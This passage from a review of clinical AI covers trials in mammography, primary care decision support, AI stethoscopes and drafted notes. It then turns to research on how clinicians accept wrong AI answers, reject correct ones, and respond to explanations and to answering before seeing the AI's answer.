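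PRAIM can also be used to estimate how much time it takes to check the AI's "normal" results. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 of them had cancer. A reading took 39 seconds on average, so reading all these mammograms once would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. This is close to the 100 hours for the low-scored mammograms in MASAI. The PRAIM researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the increase in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

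The AI can also read scans separately from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had called it normal.

### An adviser during the consultation

While a radiologist answers one question about a set of images, a primary care clinician can face almost any complaint and has to gather the evidence before anyone can interpret it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a Kenyan trial that tested a language model as an adviser at primary care clinics run by the company Penda Health. Most of the care there comes from clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior doctor to ask.

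The adviser, AI Consult, works inside the electronic patient record. The officer talks to the patient, examines them, and types in the symptoms, findings, diagnosis and treatment. The software automatically sends these entries, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones now outperform. A green signal means the model found no problem, yellow means a minor one, and red means a serious one. The officer can then read the advice and follow it, change it or ignore it.

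The officer has seen the patient, so he is in a good position to interpret the advice. But the model receives only what he types. If he forgets to check a feverish child for a stiff neck, the model's advice may include that check, but it can't reflect what he would have found.

Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group than in the other group. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care and being harmed by a wrong prescription. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the result therefore depends on the adjustment, and either difference could be due to chance. The researchers gave a plausible range of 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

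The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from any adviser when most patients get better anyway. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

The patients' records did improve. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the later trial, though, officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect the model's writing rather than better care.

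The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision justified in only 284 cases. Of the other 716 decisions, at least 634 concerned good advice, because the advice was poor or neutral in only 82 cases. In most of these 634, the officer presumably followed the advice only in part or ignored it. Like the kidney specialists with GPT-5, the officers seem to have lost more by not using good advice than by trusting bad advice.

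Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult. An independent review attributed none of the deaths or hospital admissions during the trial to the AI. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool, but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

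### AI stethoscopes that few doctors kept using

The TRICORDER trial gave British family doctors an AI stethoscope that checks for three heart problems: a weakly pumping heart (a common form of heart failure), atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and heart valve disease. The doctor holds it to the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Software then gives a yes-or-no answer for each problem, and the doctor decides whether to order a blood test or a scan to confirm the result.

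In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 to carry on as usual. Together the practices had more than 1.5 million patients. Under the trial's protocol, which has the same main title, the practices would be in north-west London and rural North Wales, and clinicians would decide when to use the device.

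After a year, practices with the stethoscopes had not found more heart failure than the other practices. Their rate of new diagnoses was 0.94 times as high, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02. This is probably because clinicians hardly used the device. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about one per user per month, covering less than 2% of registered patients. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscopes or rarely used them after 12 months. Kelshiker told the site that the device added steps to routine care and did not work well with the practices' record systems.

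News coverage before the full publication had been much more positive. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, traces it to a talk at a cardiology conference. The encouraging figures came from comparing patients whom doctors had examined with the stethoscope to patients they had not. Medcalf's article from Imperial College London, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports that the examined patients had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure. But doctors chose whom to examine. They would naturally pick patients with shortness of breath or swollen ankles, who are more likely to have heart failure whether or not the stethoscope helps. The randomised comparison avoids this problem because it counts every patient in both groups of practices.

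Two thirds of the patients whom the stethoscope flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it, according to Digital Health. Most people who visit a family doctor are unlikely to have heart failure, so this doesn't necessarily mean the software is poor, but each false alarm could lead to more tests and worry.

An AI stethoscope did better in a randomised trial in Nigeria, cited in *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, where it doubled the detection of a heart muscle disease linked to pregnancy compared with routine obstetric care. Staff there were looking for one disease in one group of patients, which is simpler than deciding during every consultation whether to get out another device.

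### Drafts that a clinician edits and signs

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with knee pain. A language model turns a recording of their conversation into a draft note with the symptoms, findings and plan. The doctor reads the draft, corrects "left knee" to "right knee", adds that the patient can't take ibuprofen, and signs the note, which has no effect without her signature.

She can check this draft fairly easily because she was in the room and remembers what happened. A letter summarising a two-week hospital stay is harder to check, because other people treated the patient for most of that time and she would have to reread their notes to find out what the letter leaves out.

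The Penda paper cites a pilot trial in Japan by Takayama and colleagues (2025), in which clinicians worked with notes drafted by a language model. These notes were better in every category than notes clinicians wrote alone, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency. The AI-drafted, physician-revised explanations of end-of-life care described earlier also received high marks. But both results concern the quality of documents, which isn't enough to show that patients benefit. In the Kenyan trial, the notes clearly improved, but any effect on patients' health was too small to detect.

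### What the successes share

The strongest results so far are in mammography. Sánchez similarly finds the best evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In both, the AI points to something the clinician can look at for herself.

MASAI's results are convincing because the researchers waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A study that measured only how often radiologists agreed with the AI, or how much they liked it, could not have shown that it was safe for radiologists to read less. Because TRICORDER and the Penda trial also measured what happened to patients, we know that a promising stethoscope and better notes did not clearly help them.

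The task in mammography is also narrow. Every woman has the same kind of images taken, and the radiologist only has to decide whether to recall her. Developers can train the software on many past cases with known outcomes, and hospitals can measure its errors. Penda's adviser covered fevers, rashes, injuries and high blood pressure, so even a large benefit for one of these would barely have changed the overall result.

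The radiologists also looked at the original images. In hundreds of cases where the AI rated a mammogram as extra high risk, they could see that the suspicious spot was harmless. A family doctor with an AI stethoscope can't check its answer by listening more carefully, because the software analyses differences that are "undetectable to the human ear", according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. To check it, she needs a blood test or a scan, which takes days or weeks.

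How the AI fitted into the working day probably mattered too. In MASAI, the software ran automatically on every mammogram in the AI group and reduced radiologists' existing work. The stethoscope added work, and doctors could choose not to use it. But Penda's adviser also ran automatically, so convenience alone doesn't explain the difference.

None of these features guarantees a benefit to patients. LungIMPACT, the English chest X-ray trial, had a fairly narrow task, measured real outcomes and used trained readers who looked at the images, but faster reports didn't lead to faster diagnoses.

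The mammography results could also change as radiologists get used to the AI. The PRAIM data come from an early period when they were still learning to work with it. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show the AI to be safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. The number of cancers found in a trial doesn't show how closely each reader checked the AI. Measuring that requires a test with planted errors.

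## Why do clinicians accept wrong AI answers and reject right ones?

Researchers often test how well clinicians check an AI's answers by giving them some deliberately wrong answers and counting how many they correct. In most of these experiments, the clinicians miss a large share. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

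A clinician who can't tell whether the AI is right has to go by something else, such as how confident she feels or how ordinary the answer looks. These cues can lead the same clinician to accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

### How a wrong answer takes hold

Suppose a radiologist opens a healthy woman's mammogram that the software has already labelled suspicious. The radiologist sees the label before forming an opinion. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) note in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that this is the most common order in practice.

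The radiologist starts by looking for whatever might have prompted the software's label. Many healthy breasts contain something that could fit, such as a dense patch or a few white specks, which she would have passed over without the software. If she finds one, she may treat it as support for the label. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes.

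Agreeing is also easier for her than disagreeing. She can agree by signing, but to disagree she has to look again, perhaps fetch older images or ask a colleague, and be ready to explain herself if the woman turns out to have cancer. The extra work also rarely catches an error. If the AI is wrong on one image in 50, and an independent reading takes two minutes and catches half of the errors, she spends 200 minutes for each error she catches. Trusting an AI that is nearly always right is often sensible. It becomes a bias when she accepts an answer despite having evidence in front of her that it is wrong.

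An image without any marks can mislead her too, because it gives her no spot to examine and an easy reason to stop searching.

This account is plausible, but no single experiment has traced all of its steps. Part of what looks like automation bias may also be the ordinary way people take advice when they are unsure. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

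### Mammograms with the wrong label

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the AI. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

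| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The catch rate, shown in the last column, was low even for the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' experience. Thomas Dratsch found this surprising, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

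All three groups rejected about one in five of the correct suggestions (third column). Inexperienced radiologists accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions and possibly as many as 80% of the wrong ones, so their agreement may have had almost nothing to do with whether a suggestion was correct. Very experienced radiologists accepted about the same share of correct suggestions but at most 55% of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart without being more sceptical of AI in general.

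At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would get about 62% of the 40 test mammograms right, and a very experienced one about 71%. Copying every AI suggestion would have given 70%, so even the very experienced radiologist's checking would add almost nothing.

The experiment doesn't show how well these radiologists would have done alone. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drop from 80% to 20% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

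*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI, as they searched for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating in 19 of 30 readings either way.

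It isn't clear why experience protected readers fully here but only partially with mammograms. The numbers are small, so the difference may be due to chance. It may also be easier to dismiss a mark on a particular blood vessel, which the reader can inspect, than a category assigned to a whole breast.

### When the AI marks nothing

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study of what happens when the AI fails to mark a cancer. A team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. Cameras tracked their eyes. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in the final test set.

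In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. So when they used the AI, they missed cancers they could find by themselves.

False marks had the opposite effect. In the 14 cases where the AI had marked something harmless, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked an area for recall when reading unaided, but only two did with the AI, even though it had marked three places. Those marks had low scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

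The readers may well have looked at many of the cancers they missed and decided that they were harmless because the AI hadn't marked them. In the eye tracking, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI instead of 0.47 without it, and stayed on each point for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are tiny compared with the fall in sensitivity. With only ten readers, this explanation is a guess.

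### Physicians who had trained to use AI

Dratsch's radiologists may have known little about how AI fails. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who knew more, having all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically.

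In this randomised trial, run in 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Reading ChatGPT's (GPT-4o) suggestions was optional, and physicians could also use their usual resources. Half the physicians got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

Physicians given the faulty suggestions scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for physicians given the faulty suggestions and 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

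These averages cover all six cases, although only three had planted errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the physicians must have named the right diagnosis in between 54% and 62% of the faulty cases. That is a large drop from 90%, but it is still more than half. Some physicians may have avoided an error because they didn't read it. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of each group consulted the chatbot.

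Twenty hours of training didn't make the physicians in this trial immune to bad advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without the chatbot, so the 14-point difference is between good advice and partly bad advice. The harm compared with no advice could be smaller.

### When patients' results don't correct the mistake

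In two online experiments with 223 physicians, Vinas and colleagues tested whether clinicians discover an AI's errors by seeing what happens to their patients.

Each physician imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a new drug. They saw 60 patients one by one, 30 of whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict the drug's effect. In the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

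The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients in the "highly sensitive" group and 56% of those in the other group. Afterwards they rated how well it worked on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. The researchers treat 50 as the right answer for both groups, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points.

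The physicians' own choices help to explain why they didn't notice. This is roughly what an average physician would have seen:

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who got the drug | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| of whom recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Patients who did not get it | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| of whom recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 |

A physician who keeps a rough mental count of recoveries sees more of them in the "highly sensitive" group, as the AI predicted, but only because she treated more of that group. To find the error, she would have to compare the recovery rates of treated patients, which were 70% in both groups. She would also need to know how patients fare without the drug, but she left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

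In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

These ratings may exaggerate the physicians' confusion somewhat. The ratings for the "highly sensitive" group in both experiments are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better, without subtracting how often untreated patients did. That would explain a high rating for a useless drug, but not why the rating depended on the label.

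Distrust of AI didn't seem to help. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was unreliable, or who disliked AI in general, gave the drug in much the same pattern as everyone else.

The physicians had some excuse for trusting the label, though. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and Vinas and colleagues suspect the physicians assumed it had. Someone who believes a label is based on data from thousands of patients shouldn't abandon it after seeing 17 treated patients in one group and 27 in the other. Doctors with real patients would also have medical histories and test results, but much of the problem would remain. A doctor who withholds a drug because of an AI's prediction never finds out whether it would have worked, and she may wait months for the results of the treatments she does give.

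### Errors that survive editing

An error is hard to notice if the text around it reads normally. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) measured this in a trial at a children's emergency department, using errors the AI had made by itself. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge papers assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. The final analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

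Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had spelled out wrongly.

The difference makes sense. If a draft mentions a fever the child never had, it clashes with what the doctor remembers. But suppose she wrote "LFTs normal", meaning liver function tests, and the model expanded this to "lung function tests normal". That sounds like something a doctor would write, so she may have to check the original note to see that it's wrong.

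The mistakes that got through seem to have been minor. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the papers about equally well in both groups. A wrong expansion could matter more for a patient with a complicated illness.

*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, also finds that checking helps a great deal but misses some errors. It cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review suggests omissions may be particularly hard to catch. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so someone who signs after 30 seconds has probably not checked it properly.

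### Why clinicians turn down good advice

The kidney specialists with GPT-5, the clinical officers in Kenya and the 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays all made too little use of good advice. The physicians in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial may have done the same. According to Sánchez, the researchers suggested that the chatbot may have helped these physicians so little because they wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial tested none of these explanations.

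Clinicians who cling to a first idea could make both kinds of mistake. The radiologist in the opening example saw the AI's label first and fitted the image to it. A kidney specialist who has already written down her own diagnosis may fit the AI's suggestion to that diagnosis or explain it away. So the order of the two opinions may partly determine whether the AI's errors or the clinician's go uncorrected.

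Clinicians may also put too much weight on how sure they feel. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 senior heart specialists in Britain how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action when an AI contradicted it. The average answer was 65% if the specialist had found no coronary artery disease (narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart) but the AI had, and 69% in the reverse case.

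Whether 65% confidence is enough to overrule the AI depends on how accurate the AI is. A specialist who is 65% sure that a patient is healthy puts the odds of disease at 35 to 65. A flag from the AI in the first worked example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, multiplies those odds by 18, which makes them 630 to 65, or a 91% chance of disease. Doing nothing would then usually be a mistake. A weaker AI whose flag only doubles the odds would make them 70 to 65, or about a 52% chance. In that case the two opinions nearly cancel out, and the obvious next step is another test.

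The calculation assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the clinician's, and a flag is weaker evidence if both have misread the same shadow. But it shows that no fixed level of confidence can be right for every AI. A clinician who doesn't know the AI's error rates can't work out how firmly to hold to her own judgment.

Most of the specialists did not plan to ignore the AI. Their most common response to a disagreement was to order more tests, and many would ask a colleague or recheck the patient's records. When they had found disease and the AI had not, specialists with more confidence in AI wanted to be surer of themselves before overruling it. Years of experience made no clear difference. But these answers were about imagined patients, and specialists may behave differently under time pressure.

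### When cardiologists and AI disagree about real patients

Mahdavi and colleagues also examined disagreements in a clinical trial. The 854 patients had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows how the heart moves at rest and while it works hard. Software called EchoGo Pro analysed the images and reported whether the patient had a high or low risk of severe coronary artery disease. It rejected 222 scans because of poor image quality, while the cardiologists found only 10 inconclusive. In 625 cases, both gave a definite answer:

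| | AI: high risk | AI: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist: disease | 38 | 77 |
| Cardiologist: no disease | 36 | 474 |

The AI and the cardiologist agreed on 82% of these patients, mostly because both thought the patient was healthy. When the AI reported a high risk, the cardiologist disagreed almost half the time (36 of 74).

Those 36 can't be counted as wrongful overrides, because the study measured agreement and had no independent test of who was right. The cardiologists and the software also assessed slightly different things. The software's "high risk" meant that an artery had narrowed by at least 70%, while the cardiologist looked for any part of the heart wall that moved abnormally under stress. A patient with a milder narrowing could have an abnormal scan and a low risk of severe disease, and then neither answer would be wrong.

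Cardiologists disagreed with the software more often for patients already known to have coronary artery disease (28%, compared with 16% for everyone else). They knew these patients' histories, while the software had only the images. A cardiologist should use that history to raise or lower her estimate of the prior risk, but it can also give her a convincing reason to dismiss a correct result, and the agreement figures don't distinguish between these cases.

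Past false alarms give clinicians another reason to dismiss advice. Sánchez describes an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only 12% of its alerts were right. A nurse who dismisses every alert will be right about seven times out of eight, so her distrust is reasonable, but she will also dismiss the correct alerts. The model also missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Staff who see alerts for one patient at a time can't easily work out either figure, so it is hard for them to learn how much to trust the model.

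### Do planted errors predict everyday practice?

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than most AI in clinical use. It was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms in Dratsch's study, on half of the cases for one of Qazi's groups, and on 47% of the eye-tracking cases. If radiologists catch 20% of the AI's errors, 24 errors remain in every 100 images when the AI is wrong on 30% of them, compared with fewer than two when it is wrong on 2%.

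But the catch rate probably wouldn't stay the same. A radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 images has many chances to become suspicious, while one who sees a wrong suggestion every few weeks may have stopped expecting them and could catch an even smaller share. On the other hand, she would also have older images, the patient's symptoms and a real person's health to think about, which could make her more careful. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

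Radiologists also read differently when they know that a test contains many cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than normal screening produces. Without AI, their sensitivity was markedly higher and their specificity markedly lower than those of the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. Presumably they were quicker to suspect cancer because they expected to find it. With AI, their sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity rose by 28%, while the average time per examination dropped from 21 to 13 seconds. These figures might be quite different in a clinic where more than 99 in 100 women are healthy.

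Planted errors may not resemble real ones, either. Qazi's team inserted clinically significant errors, which physicians might notice more readily than subtle ones. A real AI is more likely to fail on difficult cases, where the clinician is also unsure. The discharge-summary trial avoids this problem because its errors came from a real model working on real patients' records. Clinicians in that trial caught 82% of unsupported statements and 27% of wrong abbreviations, which suggests that a single figure for how well clinicians check an AI would be misleading.

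Strong automation bias doesn't mean patients would be better off without the AI. In MASAI, radiologists knew the AI's score when they read each image, and the AI group had no more interval cancers than the group without AI. If low scores led the radiologists to overlook some cancers, the AI appears to have made up for this by helping them find others.

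## Can people be made and kept good at checking AI?

To make people better checkers, developers can have the software explain its answers or warn when one looks doubtful, and hospitals can have staff write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. Training is another option, but the physicians misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's answers had already taken a 20-hour course on such tools.

A remedy improves a checker only if it helps her tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Some remedies just make her agree with the AI more often, which can look like progress. Suppose a checker catches 50% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 20% of its right answers. A new feature makes her more trusting, so she overrides the AI half as often, whether it is right or wrong. She now catches 25% of the errors and wrongly overrides 10% of the right answers.

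| Accuracy after her check | AI that is 90% accurate | AI that is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 77% | 68% |
| With the feature | 83.5% | 64% |

The feature looks like a success with the stronger AI and a failure with the weaker one, but she is no better at spotting errors in either case. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make a feature look useful when it only discourages disagreement.

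### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to give the checker something to test. If an AI calls a beer review positive and highlights the words behind that answer, a reader can see whether those words support it. Several experiments had seemed to confirm that this helps, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the AI alone in these experiments was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one of them, people were 51% accurate at spotting fake reviews by themselves and 75% accurate with the AI, while the AI alone was 87% accurate.

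Bansal's team therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that people would not do better just by agreeing with it. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

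People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but the explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The researchers also tried giving reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. In their pilot study, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when they saw evidence for both sides, but in the main study the added reasons did not significantly improve accuracy.

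These participants could read a whole beer review in seconds, so the highlighted words added little. An explanation might be more useful to a doctor with a difficult case.

### Who can use an explanation?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared how 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. The AI gave its answer and confidence, either alone or with one of three additions: similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or a plain-language explanation written by a language model (*New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, in the trade publication HospiMedica).

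The plain-language explanations affected laypeople most. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that they raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points measured from the same starting level, the explanations help on average if the AI is right more than 62% of the time. With an AI that is 90% accurate, laypeople's accuracy would rise by almost 10 points overall. Even then, people shown a wrong diagnosis would be worse off with the explanations, and some of them may have a skin cancer that the AI has called harmless.

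Physicians' accuracy, by contrast, held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to wrong answers more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, the lead author, thinks this is because experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence.

Suppose the AI says a mole is harmless because its border is regular. A patient can see that the border is regular and feel that he has checked the answer. A physician can see the same border but knows that some melanomas have regular borders, so the explanation is much weaker evidence for her.

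In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu adds that the people with the most to gain from AI are often the easiest to mislead. This is a problem whenever the AI is the expert, because a checker who knows much less than the AI is in much the same position as the patient with the mole.

### Which explanations help radiologists?

The form of an explanation may matter even for specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. GPT-4 wrote all of the text, including the mistakes.

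| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's first answer was right | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

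(The last column gives a range where the figure depended on whether the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis.)

Step-by-step reasoning did best, but the last column doesn't really support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that it helps physicians find the AI's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation. The advantage seems to have come from GPT-4 giving more accurate answers when asked to reason step by step, and from radiologists sometimes being readier to accept its right ones. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained a mistake, 94% of radiologists' answers followed GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 81% with the plain output.

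The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the accuracy of the AI. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. But it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. This second comparison may be too strict, because it leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference to GPT-4's answers. In any case, GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists.

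Doctors shown the list of five diagnoses usually followed the first one even when it was wrong, although the list was meant to resemble how they normally weigh alternatives. Going by GPT-4's accuracy figures, its first answer was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of anything that isn't on it. This would explain why the doctors missed diagnoses that GPT-4 left out, but not why they passed over right ones that it listed. With only four to seven wrong answers per format, one or two unusual cases could have changed these percentages a lot.

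### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that makes people think before accepting advice. In the usual version, the human-first order described earlier, people record their own answer before they see the AI's.

The dermatology study gives this idea some support. Both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Plain-language explanations led to particularly strong deference when they came first.

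Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an AI that had worked well starts to fail. Their 48 participants listened to 40 heart recordings and called each one normal or abnormal. The paper refers to them all as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They had actually chosen its answers themselves, so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

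Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs.

In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI was right 90% of the time. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. Every AI answer in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer caught 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Results varied widely within each group of 24, so this gap could be due to chance, but there was no sign that answering first helped.

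The participants who answered first had useful opinions of their own, and their unaided answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks. In the last block, the AI contradicted every right first answer and agreed with every wrong one, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a right one.

They also became less confident in their own first answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were no less accurate. They seem to have taken the disagreements as evidence that they themselves were wrong. Their trust in the AI fell later, from 3.40 on a five-point scale in the first block to 3.03 in the last.

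This was reasonable, given what they had been told. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. If their errors are unrelated, the odds are 0.96 × 0.20 to 0.04 × 0.80, or 6 to 1 in favour of the AI. Thinking carefully first doesn't change these odds much. Participants needed to find out that the 96% figure was no longer true, but nobody told them which answers had been right. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

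The kidney specialists who used GPT-5 also answered first, but they had the opposite problem and mostly kept their own wrong answers. So answering first can lead people to defer to the AI too much or too little, perhaps depending on how sure they are of their answer.

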